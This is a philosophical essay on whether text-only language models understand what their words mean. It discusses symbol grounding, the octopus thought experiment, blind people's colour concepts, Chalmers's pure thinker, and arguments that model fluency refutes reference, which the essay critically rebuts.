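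A set of words is enough to define all the other words in a dictionary if it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) searched for the smallest such sets in four English dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
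| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Between 1 and 2 percent of the words are enough to define all the others. The figures for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum, because finding the exact minimum becomes extremely slow as the network grows. The researchers used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order. As Harnad warns, a child could not simply learn 400 words by pointing and the rest from a book, because lexicographers write dictionaries for adults who already know a great deal.

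The calculation proves that people must learn some words other than by definition, but not that they learn them through the senses. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), an earlier paper from this line of research, says that people "almost certainly" learn them this way, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues describe this as an underlying assumption.

Their own data give it mixed support. Most of the Kernel is what they call the Core, a large group of words that all help to define one another. People learn Core words early and use them often, but on average these words are no more concrete than the words outside the Kernel. At least half the words in each minimal set came from the Core. The rest came from small groups around it and were more concrete, as one would expect of words that people learn by pointing. But Picard, Lord and colleagues (2013), in *Hidden Structure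 and Function in the Lexicon*, had described those surrounding words as less concrete, so this pattern may depend on the method.

### Harnad on language models

Harnad, in *Language writ large* (2025), applies his theory to language models through a dialogue with GPT-4. He admits to being surprised by what ChatGPT can do, and says everyone else should admit it too, but he denies that it understands anything. The words in a dictionary, he writes, are "parasitic" on the grounding of the lexicographers who wrote it. A model's words depend in the same way on the people who wrote its training text. The model also can't ground new words by definition, because defining "zebra" as "a horse with stripes" helps only a learner for whom "horse" and "stripes" are already grounded.

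The model can still help people who have a base vocabulary. Harnad imagines someone shipwrecked on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. Alone, the castaway has to find out which are safe by trying them. A companion who knows the difference can explain it, if the castaway already understands the words for the relevant colours, shapes and smells. In a December 2025 note in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad adds that the source of the explanation need not be grounded, so it could be a book or a language model.

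In the same note, Harnad calls what the models do cheating. He distinguishes the usual Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, from a robotic version in which it must also act on the things it talks about. He accepts that language models pass the conversational test, but says they do it by matching patterns across an enormous store of text written by people with senses. He objects to the source of their performance, not its quality. Borrowing from other people cannot be his whole objection, since Putnam depends on people who can recognise elms for his own ability to refer to them. For Harnad, the difference is that Putnam has a grounded vocabulary of his own to build on.

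Harnad's account also explains why a text-only model can be fluent without refuting the idea that meaning depends on perception. People with senses produced the patterns the model learned and interpret what it writes. The model would be a counterexample only if its words had meaning for the model itself, which he denies.

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. On their definition of meaning, which relates expressions to what speakers intend to communicate, understanding is recovering the intention from the expression. These intentions concern something outside language, but it need not be anything one can see or touch. It could be a bank account or an imaginary world. Text records only the expressions, so they argue that no amount of it can teach a system the relation. Their thought experiment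 goes as follows:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable.
2. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics. It learns to predict B's replies and notices which words occur in similar contexts.
3. O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because its purpose is mostly social.
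4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it cannot try the design. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do when A wrote similar things. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply.
5. A bear attacks A. She has grabbed some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O has no idea what she means and cannot help. Bender and Koller say that O would fail the Turing test here, if the bear did not eat A before she noticed.

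They prompted GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, with the emergency. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

The emergency tests both whether O's words connect with bears and whether O has any useful information about them. O has read only the messages of two islanders, who may never have discussed bears. If they had once argued at length about how to fend one off with sharpened sticks, O could have passed the advice on and helped A, whether or not O knew what a bear was. B might have had nothing useful to suggest despite knowing what a bear is.

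Bender and Koller reply that more text would not help O, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That would be true of a system that looked up its answers in a list, but a neural network computes its predictions for each passage, including new ones, so it needs no stored replies.

### Talking badly and talking without meaning

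The octopus story combines two claims that need different evidence. The *performance claim* is that a system without grounding would eventually talk badly. The *meaning claim* is that its words would mean nothing to it, however well it talked.

Bender and Koller write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and one of their examples is a sum. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never continued with "eight". They argue that the problem is beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. GPT-3, a model of that kind from the same year as their paper, could reliably add two-digit numbers when its prompt included a few worked examples.

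Others have made weaker versions of the performance claim. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that the models' common sense is "skin deep", in an essay that the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). Harnad suggested in 1990 that a lack of grounding might explain symbolic AI's limited success. Searle did not make the claim, because his argument assumes that the room's answers are perfect.

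Text-only models have made the performance claim very hard to defend. Current models of this kind can do the sum, comment on the design of a catapult and give sensible advice about bears. Chalmers reports that a text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on law school exams and other standardised tests as a version also trained on images. Even Harnad now accepts that language models pass the conversational Turing test.

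A defender of the claim could reply that today's chatbots have also been trained on people's judgments, which contain more than form. That is a fair point about chatbots, but it does not explain how GPT-3 could do arithmetic without that training. A defender could also reply that the tests so far have not been sensitive enough, but unless somebody specifies which test a text-only model will fail, no result could count against the claim. A text-only model cannot pick out a coconut from a row of objects, but this failure does not support the claim, because a person at the other end of a telegraph cable could not do it either.

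The meaning claim does not predict any particular mistake, so none of this refutes it and no conversation can support it. It has to rest on a theory of what meaning requires, and van Duijn and colleagues describe researchers as still "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they write. One way to test such a theory is to look at speakers who lack one of the senses, and at words that seem to have little to do with perception.

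### Concepts made from perception

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that concepts are made from perception itself. In his theory, when people think about coffee, they partly re-enact its smell and taste, the warmth of the cup and the movement of lifting it. He opposed the view that the mind turns what it perceives into *amodal* symbols, which belong to no particular sense and are as arbitrary as words. He objected that nobody had explained how the mind does this, a difficulty that *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* discusses as the *transduction problem*.

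Some evidence supports this view. Language about actions activates areas of the brain that control movement, and language about colour activates visual areas, as *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) reports. But these findings do not show whether re-enactment is necessary for understanding a word, helps without being necessary, or is a side effect.

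The theory also has a strong and a weak form, with very different consequences for language models. In the strong form, every concept consists partly of sensory material, so a system without senses would have no concepts like ours. In the weak form, only some concepts do, such as red. Chalmers describes a consensus that people use both sensory and amodal representations, and says that the evidence on abstract subjects such as mathematics strongly favours amodal ones. That supports the weak form. Even if the strong form is true of people, it need not be true of machines, and Chalmers notes that Barsalou allows that an AI system might have amodal concepts.

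### What people born blind know about colour

In 1690 John Locke described a blind man who thought that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke believed that blind people could learn that marigolds are yellow without ever understanding what yellow is. Psychologists have since tested how much blind people understand about color.

Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the odd one out of a group. The two groups did equally well in most cases, according to the news site Inverse. However, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) mentions that both groups judged elephants larger than cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows.

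Blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. This is odd if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions. The researchers think the blind participants instead worked out what animals look like from what they knew about each kind of animal and where it lives.

Bedny's group then studied colour directly and found that people born blind understood, as sighted people did, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (US National Eye Institute, 2021). Emma Barratt of the British Psychological Society reports that they also made similar inferences about objects they had never heard of, and that this knowledge almost certainly comes from language. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early blind people even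 share a less rational association. They think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

Blind and sighted people may reach the same judgments in different ways. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which both groups judged how similar pairs of colours were from the words alone. The similarities were reflected in the activity of a visual area in sighted participants and a language-related area in blind participants. This fits the idea that sighted people use visual information when they think about colour, but also shows that people can do the task without it. For words such as "sparkle" and "flash", *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found no sign of perceptual coding even in sighted people.

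None of these participants was like a text-only model. People born blind can touch, hear, smell and move, so they have a grounded vocabulary, and Harnad could say that they build "red" from it as others build "zebra". However, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, including Harnad, write that people must experience a new sensation at first hand to understand any word that refers to it, such as "ochre". On that view, someone born blind does not understand "red", although they can use it to refer to red things, reason about it and explain why bananas share a colour. It seems more accurate to say that they partly understand the word but lack one way of knowing what it stands for. If so, a missing sense limits how well a speaker understands a word without making the word meaningless.

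### Numbers

Mathematical words are harder for the theory than colour words, because it is not clear which of the senses they would depend on. Children learn "two" from fingers and apples, but how people learn a word is not necessarily part of what it means. "Seven" applies equally to apples, reasons and prime numbers. Nobody has perceived a collection of 10¹⁰⁰ things, yet mathematicians use the number without difficulty.

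Harnad can again reply that people define large numbers in terms of small ones, so only the small ones need grounding. In the 2025 dialogue, he treats mathematics as a part of natural language that gets its meaning from the people who use it, while a computer doing the same calculation only follows rules about the shapes of symbols. Yet he exempts grammatical words such as "if", which he says has no referent and can be learned from its distribution in text. The meaning claim looks weakest for number words, because someone who can count, add and compare with "seven" seems to have mastered the word in much the same way as "if", and it is not obvious what sensory contact would add.

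This is a problem for theories based on the senses, but less clearly a problem for referential theories in general. If numbers are abstract objects, "seven" could refer to one of them even though nobody can perceive it. Bender and Koller allow for this when they speak of a "world of arithmetic" to which language can relate.

### Chalmers's thinker without senses

Chalmers goes further and asks whether something could think without ever having had any senses. He is replying to the argument that language models do not think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He rejects the claim that thought requires senses by describing a *pure thinker*, a being that can think but has never had sensation or mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna had an earlier version of the idea, a floating man who comes into existence in empty space, sees and feels nothing, and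 is still aware that he exists. No human is known to have been a pure thinker. Helen Keller became deaf and blind only after birth, and she still had touch, taste and smell.

Chalmers argues that we can apparently conceive of a system with no senses that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible unless something rules it out. He then looks for a reason to rule out such a system, such as a proof that all concepts are partly sensory or that all thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. In each case, he finds good support for the claim about some thoughts but not about all of them.

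A grounding theorist can object to the first step. We may only be imagining a machine that produces symbols *we* would interpret as a proof, and calling this "thinking" assumes what Chalmers has to show. He considers a related objection, that thinking might turn out to have a hidden nature that involves the senses. He replies that a being that did everything we ordinarily take thinking to involve would be either thinking or doing something just as good. He admits that his arguments are "far from conclusive", but they do mean that his opponents need a reason to think that *all* thought requires senses, and examples like "red" do not provide one.

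Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", or think about water or Barack Obama as people do, because it would have no connection with either. He thinks it could still have concepts of number, cause, truth and itself.

Adding language removes some of these limits. A being with no senses except a channel for text could read that Obama was president and came from Hawaii, and begin to think about him, as people who know of him only from newspapers do. It would still understand "red" only in part. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses would not prevent language models from being such beings, not that they are. The being's word "Obama" is connected to Obama through the people whose sentences it reads, as in Kripke's chain, rather than through its own perception. A model therefore has this connection only if reading their text is enough to join the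 chain.

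## The argument that fluent text-only models refute reference

Harnad and Chalmers both assume that words stand for things, but they disagree about what a system without senses can make of the words. Other writers question the assumption. They reason that if a system can talk this well without ever having had contact with anything, contact with things was never what gave words their meaning. Elan Barenholtz, a psychologist at Florida Atlantic University, and Leif Weatherby, who teaches German at New York University, have each recently made a version of this argument.

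### Tablets that predict themselves

In his May 2026 essay *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, Barenholtz imagines archaeologists who find clay tablets covered in unknown signs. They have no bilingual text and know of no descendants of the writers. Someone then produces an algorithm that correctly predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. This would be an extraordinary discovery, but we would still want to know what the signs mean. Barenholtz then replaces the tablets with the internet and the algorithm with a language model. All the model learns about red is where the word "red" falls in relation to "orange", "blood", "firetruck", "angry" and "stop". He writes of a word's embedding that "there is no content at the address", yet the model produces fluent text.

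He calls the property that the tablets share with ordinary text *autogeneration*. The abstract of his talk in the Wolfram Institute's *Nature's Memory* defines it as a static property of a system whose structure contains the rules for its own continuation. Autoregression, by contrast, is the procedure of producing a token, adding it to the sequence, and then producing the next one. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, he points out that a model could fill in many tokens at once and still rely on the same structure. His claim is therefore about language rather than one kind of program. He compares the models to jello, which takes the shape of its mould.

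Barenholtz draws two conclusions in the same conversation. The first is that words do not refer, at least not in the way philosophers have thought. He says language neither needs reference nor has room for it, because its internal patterns are already enough to generate the next word. The second is that human language works the same way, which he calls both obvious and very controversial. In replies to readers on his Substack, he describes human language as an LLM that exists alongside an "animal" intelligence that feels, although he does not think the brain splits words into tokens as a model does.

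Perception still has a role in this account. When Barenholtz sees the biologist Michael Levin and says "There's Michael Levin", what he sees prompts his language, much as a picture can prompt a model that accepts images. After that, language continues by its own logic. Its function is to bring about more language, mental imagery and coordinated action. The essay closes with the words "Language doesn't mean; it does", as quoted by John Bishop, a reader who commented on it.

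### Saussure's web of signs

Weatherby's *Language Machines* (2025) starts from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose lectures, published in 1916, became the founding text of structuralism. For Saussure, a sign joins a *signifier*, the sound pattern of a word, to a *signified*, a concept. Nothing about the sound of "tree" makes it suitable for trees. The concept is not ready-made either, because, according to *the third Yes*, a review of Weatherby's book, Saussure held that thought and sound are both shapeless until a language divides them up together. "Tree" means what it does partly because English also has "bush", "wood", "forest" and "timber".

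Saussure called a sign's place among the other signs its *value*. His best-known example is the French word *mouton*, which covers both the animal and its meat. *Mouton* and "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but they differ in value because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat.

Weatherby contrasts this picture with what he calls the "ladder of reference", on which words have meaning because they eventually lead down to something one can touch. Farrell (2025), in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, quotes him as saying that language models should make us abandon "this primacy of reference". A model stores relations among tokens, and Weatherby thinks its output is real language. He told his interviewer, Robin Manley, that the models have captured language but not intelligence, and that he is not sure intelligence is a coherent idea.

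Farrell explains the view by saying that, for a model, tokens refer only to other tokens. This is confusing, because "coffee" often occurs near "cup" but does not refer to the word "cup". The models have a system of distributional relations that nobody built by assigning referents to words.

Weatherby's conclusion is also milder than Barenholtz's. In the interview with Manley, he says that the whole system of signs determines meaning, "not 'reference' alone", and that the system "precipitates" reference as one of its local functions. On his view, words do refer, but only because they already have a place in the system.

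### The argument in five steps

Neither writer numbers his premises, but both rely on something like this:

1. Text-only models are linguistically competent.
2. They received only relations among tokens.
3. So relations among tokens suffice for linguistic competence.
4. A theory of meaning should posit no more than linguistic competence needs.
5. So reference is no part of meaning.

Barenholtz accepts the conclusion if "reference" has its traditional sense. Weatherby would say only that reference is secondary, but he too infers what language fundamentally is from what the models needed to produce it.

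### Fluent sentences about the wrong book

Few people who have used a current model would deny that it is linguistically competent. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend this claim in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* against some commentaries on their earlier article. One group of critics tested models with an invented word, "glart", which names a kind of alien and also means "to please", and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics had intended, and added that the answer might change if "glart" arranged its subject and object differently from "please". Claude is not a text-only model, since it also accepts images, but images would hardly help with a newly invented word.

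However, models do produce fluent falsehoods. In an example from Weatherby that Farrell quotes at length, a model gave a good account of Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. It did worse with a book by Weatherby's colleague Matthew Handelman, which connects that tradition with mathematics. The model described mathematics as socially constructed, which is not Handelman's view. Weatherby guesses that very little text exists on Handelman's topic, so the model reproduced what people writing about neighbouring topics usually say. *Computation and its Connotations*, another review of Weatherby's book, attributes the error to the fact that models mainly process how the parts of a text fit together, and so capture its general feel better than individual facts.

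The sentence about Handelman is good English. A student who misremembered the book might have written it, and nobody would say that the student couldn't speak English. So fabricated facts do not show that models lack competence in the plain sense. But we can call the sentence false only if it is about Handelman. Anyone who judges a model by whether its answers are correct is comparing its words with the things they stand for.

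If competence includes getting things right, then describing what the models are good at already involves reference. The argument has its best chance if competence means only coherence and aptness. The first premise is then true, but people also use language to inform, mislead and correct one another, and a theory of meaning might have to explain that as well.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, would resist even the modest premise. They object that claims about models' linguistic abilities assume that "a natural language" is a distinct and complete thing that data can capture. This is a good reason not to equate written fluency with everything people do in conversation. But the argument could rely on written fluency alone, since written words have meaning too.

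### How travel writing records a map

The second premise correctly describes the form of the data, as the relabelled corpus of zilps and morvs showed. But the relations among tokens also depend on the things people were talking about when they produced them.

The Italian cities Turin, Milan, Verona and Venice lie roughly in a line from west to east. The table gives made-up counts of travel articles that mention each pair.

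| | Turin | Milan | Verona | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turin | – | 60 | 20 | 8 |
| Milan | 60 | – | 55 | 25 |
| Verona | 20 | 55 | – | 70 |
| Venice | 8 | 25 | 70 | – |

Travellers tend to combine cities that are close together, so suppose that the counts fall with distance. Someone who has never seen a map of Italy can then work out the order of the cities along the line. Turin and Venice appear together less often than any other pair, so they must be the two ends. Turin appears more often with Milan than with Verona, so Milan comes next to Turin. The order is therefore Turin, Milan, Verona, Venice, or the reverse, because the table doesn't show which end is west.

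A reader who did not know that these were cities could still arrange the four names in a line, without knowing that the line had anything to do with space. The reader could not learn from the table alone what the line means, but the table does contain a fact about Italy. If Venice lay between Turin and Milan, people would have planned different trips and written different articles, and the counts would have been different. Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) argue more generally that the statistics of a text reflect meaning because people embed much of it in their habits of using words, although they think the statistics capture only part of it. Harnad's complaint that models borrow their grounding from people with senses rests on the same fact.

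The left side of each of Barenholtz's tablets could easily list deliveries of sheep, and the right side could give the total. An algorithm could learn to predict the right side without any information about sheep. But the right side would be predictable because a scribe had counted sheep and added up the numbers. The algorithm's success would show that someone can continue the tablets without knowing what they are about, but it wouldn't show that the tablets are about nothing.

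### Continuing a language and starting one

So relations among tokens are enough for competence in one sense. A learner given enough text by people who already have a language can learn to continue that text. It doesn't follow that a language could have arisen from such relations alone.

Two readers of Barenholtz's essay press this point in their comments. Bishop, drawing on the linguist Roy Harris, argues that the models have revealed the structure of an archive of what people once said, which is not the same as language. Phillip Hart points out that the structure had to come from somewhere. He mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, whose learners created its rules as they learned it. He thinks people first connect words with things and with each other's purposes, and a system that a machine could continue emerges only after that.

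Self-prediction alone would not favour anything like a language. The easiest text to predict repeats a single word, such as "coffee", forever. After the first few words, a model could give the next one a probability of almost 1, so its loss would be close to zero. Nobody writes this way, because people need to say different things when different things have happened. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's original article, Jennifer Culbertson and colleagues make the related argument that research on the evolution of language suggests the need to communicate keeps languages from becoming highly predictable and useless. Futrell and Mahowald find this compelling, and agree that a complete explanation of language must include communication.

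A reader of Barenholtz's Substack raises a weaker objection, that a system limited to its corpus could never invent new symbols, as scientists did with complex numbers and Feynman diagrams. But a model can define a new symbol and then use it consistently, and Barenholtz emphasises that a finite body of text can support endless new sentences. The point about origins allows for models to be creative, because a model that coins a term explains it in words that people were already using to talk about things. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning from text that people wrote.

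Even if text alone is enough to make a model fluent, people may produce language in a different way. Philip Resnik, another of the commentators, imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything humans have written. He asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their heads to match those in ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch fish, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Two systems could likewise produce equally good English in different ways, and only one of them might depend on contact with things.

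Futrell and Mahowald are more optimistic than Resnik. They think that different systems facing the same task often arrive at similar solutions, and that dolphin scientists who suddenly had sharks to study would learn a great deal about catching prey. But they treat language models as a source of hypotheses about people, which researchers must then test. This view is much too weak to support Barenholtz, who writes on his Substack that if next-token prediction "solves language", it is unreasonable to propose a completely different mechanism in humans. Resnik's example shows why this inference is hasty, since echolocation solves the problem of catching fish, but sharks catch them in a different way.

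Barenholtz does have evidence about people. He mentions that readers slow down at unpredictable words, that they stumble over sentences whose beginnings mislead them, and that brain scans show patterns resembling the models' embeddings. These findings support the idea that people predict upcoming words, but they don't show that people do so from other words alone. Someone at a dinner table who hears "Could you pass the" may expect "salt" because the salt is at the other end of the table.

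Barenholtz's explanation of how children learn also weakens his argument. He suggests that models need far more words than children do partly because children get a better curriculum, with sights and sounds that arrive while they are doing things. If he is right, contact with things contributes a good deal to human language learning, even if a model with enough text can manage without it.

### What a theory of meaning has to explain

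The appeal of the fourth premise depends on assuming that a theory of meaning is a theory of how people or machines produce fluent speech. Theories should not include unnecessary parts, and if fluent speech needs no relation between words and things, such a relation can look unnecessary.

Lewis had separated these subjects in 1970, when he distinguished describing a language from describing the people who use it. In *Languages and Language* (1975), he explained how the two connect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* summarizes his view of a language as a function from sentences to meanings. Such a function is an abstract object, and countless such functions are used by nobody. A population uses one of them if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes his definition of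 truthfulness as trying never to utter sentences that are not true in the language. Trust is believing that others are truthful, and so coming to believe what they say.

Suppose that a villager leaves a note saying "The key is under the blue pot." Swapped English is an imaginary language exactly like English except that "blue" applies to red things and "red" to blue ones. In Swapped English, the note is true if the key is under the red pot. According to Lewis, the villagers use English and not Swapped English because they try to write "under the blue pot" only when the key is under the blue one, and those who read it expect to find the key there. If neuroscientists discovered that the villagers' brains choose every word by next-token prediction, this convention would remain in place, and "blue" would still apply to blue things.

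Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that Lewis leaves open how sentences get their meanings. Names might get their referents through causal chains, as Kripke thought, or through senses, as Frege thought. So Lewis has not proved any particular theory of reference, but his distinction does show that one can explain where a speaker's words come from without saying what they mean. For example, a sorting machine sends a letter to the right street by reading the digits of the postcode. An engineer can explain each step without mentioning the street, even though the postcode stands for it.

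This also answers Barenholtz's claim that language has no room for reference. He imagines reference as an additional mechanism that would have to compete with prediction to select the next word, but for Kripke and Putnam, reference is not a mechanism in the speaker's head.

In Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, people on the two planets in 1750 could have written exactly the same sentences about "water", though one group was writing about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Models trained on the two sets of text would be identical. Putnam would conclude that there is more to meaning than competence. Someone who accepts the fourth premise would conclude that the difference between H₂O and XYZ is not part of what "water" means. That view is possible, but the argument was supposed to establish it, and the models' fluency doesn't support it over Putnam's.

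Futrell and Mahowald hold that semantics must have some connection to speakers. Two of their commentators, Goodale and Mascarenhas, had defended formal semantics as the study of how meanings combine, which can treat the meanings of words such as "lion" as placeholders. Futrell and Mahowald reply that if such formal structures are at the core of linguistic competence, researchers should be able to find them in systems that have that competence. Otherwise, they say, formal semantics might be an interesting formal system, "but not a theory of language".

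Their demand is reasonable for anyone who says that speakers carry a semantic theory in their heads. Lewis doesn't need to say this, because he connects languages with people through convention. Those who do say it have no reason to give up yet. In the early 2010s, several projects, including "Frege in Space", tried to build truth-conditional semantics out of lists of numbers, with some words as lists and others as operations on those lists. The hand-built versions did not scale, but Futrell and Mahowald think that today's models may have learned something similar by themselves. If so, the models' fluency partly depends on the kind of structure that truth-conditional theorists described.

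### Why the key is under the pot

If reference does not help to produce speech, its defenders should say what it does explain. Putnam (1979), in *Reference and understanding*, argues that theories of understanding have less to do with theories of truth and reference than philosophers commonly assume. He holds that understanding a language is being able to use it, and that we can describe this ability without mentioning reference. He thinks we need truth and reference to explain why using language *succeeds*.

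We could explain how the villager came to write her note entirely in terms of her brain and her habits with words. But we also need to explain why her friend, after reading it, lifts the blue pot and finds the key. If the note had said "The key is under the red pot", it would have been just as fluent and just as predictable, but the friend would have found nothing. The original note is true because "the key" stands for a certain key, "the blue pot" stands for a certain pot, and that key is under that pot. No fact about which words usually occur together explains why only the original note helps the friend find the key.

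The same is true of advice from a text-only model. Its directions to the station are useful if they give the station's actual location, at least as the reader understands the words.

Someone can object that the friend found the key simply because it was under the blue pot, an explanation that doesn't mention reference. That may be enough for one note, but it doesn't explain why people generally do better when they act on true sentences than on false ones, whatever the sentences are about. Conceptual role theories, which locate meaning in the inferences and associations among words, also have to explain this, though they may do so in another way.

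Barenholtz accepts that language coordinates what people do. He says in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that the properties of language are "somehow" useful for this, and that it works more indirectly than people have thought. He could say that the sight of the pot prompted the villager to write "blue pot", and that the phrase then calls up an image which guides the friend's hand. *Computation and its Connotations* uses the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's names for such steps. Looking out of the window and saying "It's raining" is a *language-entry move*, and picking up an umbrella on hearing it is a *language-exit move*. But if blue pots regularly lead people to say "blue pot", and "blue pot" regularly leads people to blue pots, then the phrase has a stable connection with a kind of thing in the world. Many referential theorists would be happy to start from that connection, and the chains of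 speakers in Kripke's account are indirect too.

### Would the pattern be an accident?

On his Substack, Barenholtz answers the charge that he has confused one way of producing language with the nature of language. He argues that if language worked by other mechanisms, such as grammar or grounding, the structure that makes words predictable from earlier words would be "unaccounted for" and extremely surprising. In his view, it would be an odd coincidence for language to contain everything needed to generate it if people generated it in some other way.

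However, there would be no coincidence if the other mechanisms produced the structure. Babylonian astronomers noticed that lunar eclipses follow a cycle of about eighteen years, and they used records of past eclipses to predict new ones without needing to know how the moon moves in space. But the records contained a pattern because of the moon's orbit. Similarly, the counts for Turin and Venice follow a pattern because the cities stay where they are. Grammar accounts for much of the remaining structure in text, since people who follow the same rules put their words in similar orders.

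Barenholtz almost concedes this on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. He suggests that the physical world may be autogenerative too, since data on how things have moved are enough to predict how they will move next. If so, the earlier parts of a record can be enough to predict the later parts, even when the record is plainly about something outside itself.

His reply is stronger if it is about the amount of structure. A referential theorist could have expected text to contain some traces of the world, but not enough for fluent conversation. Bender and Koller did not expect such fluency, and they were wrong about what models would be able to do. Futrell and Mahowald think that this should change some people's minds. A distributional theorist from the 1980s could say of today's models, "I knew it could work", while a follower of Chomsky's approach to grammar could not, since the models came out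 of a different tradition. But this success supports a theory of how a system can learn and represent a language, and does not refute the claim that "Venice" stands for Venice.

### Which referential theory the argument damages

Weatherby's milder claim, that reference comes second, needs a separate answer. Saussure's example shows that things alone do not determine what a word covers, since nothing about sheep forces English to have one word for the animal and another for its meat. But to say *how* "sheep" and "mutton" differ, we have to mention animals and meat. As with "zilp" and "quandle", the patterns of use alone show that the words differ, but not which of them is for something one can eat. The other words in a language help to determine the boundaries of what a word covers, but they cannot by themselves determine what those boundaries divide. *the third Yes* similarly concludes that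 the models support Saussure's picture of a web of differences without showing that language is nothing but that web. A referential theorist can therefore accept what Saussure says about value and add that a word with a certain value also applies to certain things.

Weatherby also describes his opponents' position as narrower than it is. *Computation and its Connotations* objects that he treats Frege's term for reference, *Bedeutung*, as Frege's account of meaning. The theory that a word's meaning is simply its referent had problems long before language models existed, and Frege introduced senses because of them.

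The argument seriously weakens the picture that Wittgenstein found in Augustine, in which people learn to talk by connecting words with the objects around them. This picture may still describe how children often begin, but it is false as a claim about what any competent speaker must have done, because a text-only model can learn to use almost the whole vocabulary of English without encountering a single object. The models also refute the idea that a speaker must be acquainted with things to use their names appropriately. Anyone who still requires acquaintance has to make it a condition for understanding, and can no longer offer fluent speech as evidence that someone meets that condition.

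These are theories about speakers, and Lewis, Kripke and Putnam did not hold them. A text-only model that talks well about elms is an extreme case of Putnam's speaker who cannot recognise an elm, provided that the model's word "elm" refers to elms.

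## What text alone reveals about the perceived world

The made-up counts for Turin, Milan, Verona and Venice contained the cities' order along a line. Real text also contains traces of the world, and researchers have measured how well these preserve what people see, hear, taste and do. Their results help explain how a text-only model can write aptly about strawberries and red lights, and also show which parts of human experience it captures poorly.

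### Colours in the company of words

Psychologists can describe how a colour looks with three coordinates: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. In this space, called CIELAB, colours that look alike lie close together. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether colour words have a similar arrangement inside three early text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They placed the words in CIELAB using a study in which 51 people named 330 colour chips. The position of "red", for example, was the average position of the chips that people called "red".

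They then compared the two arrangements by representational similarity analysis, which checks whether the same pairs of items are alike in both. Suppose people see red and orange as the most alike, red and blue as the next most, and orange and blue as the least. A model that swaps the last two pairs still gets two of the three comparisons between pairs right. Kendall's tau is the proportion of comparisons that agree minus the proportion that disagree, so here it is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Complete agreement gives 1, and chance gives about 0.

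For 18 common colour words in sentences, BERT and ELECTRA reached a tau of about 0.25 at best, meaning that roughly five comparisons in eight agreed. This modest match was not accidental, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. An older method that gives each word a single fixed embedding reached 0.23, and counts of which words occur within three words of each other reached 0.17. Much of the information about colour is therefore present in simple word co-occurrence. Words that tend to appear in set phrases matched less well, as one might expect, because a phrase like "red tape" gives no information about how red looks.

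Barenholtz described the embedding of "red" as an address with no content at it. But the embeddings of colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, even though the models were trained only on text.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could use such an arrangement. They gave GPT-3 a few examples of what "left" means in a small grid world, then tested it on "right". They did the same with colour words and points in a colour space. GPT-3 learned the words it had examples for and also answered correctly for several others. Patel and Pavlick suggest that a text-only model may already have enough conceptual structure for a small amount of data to ground it.

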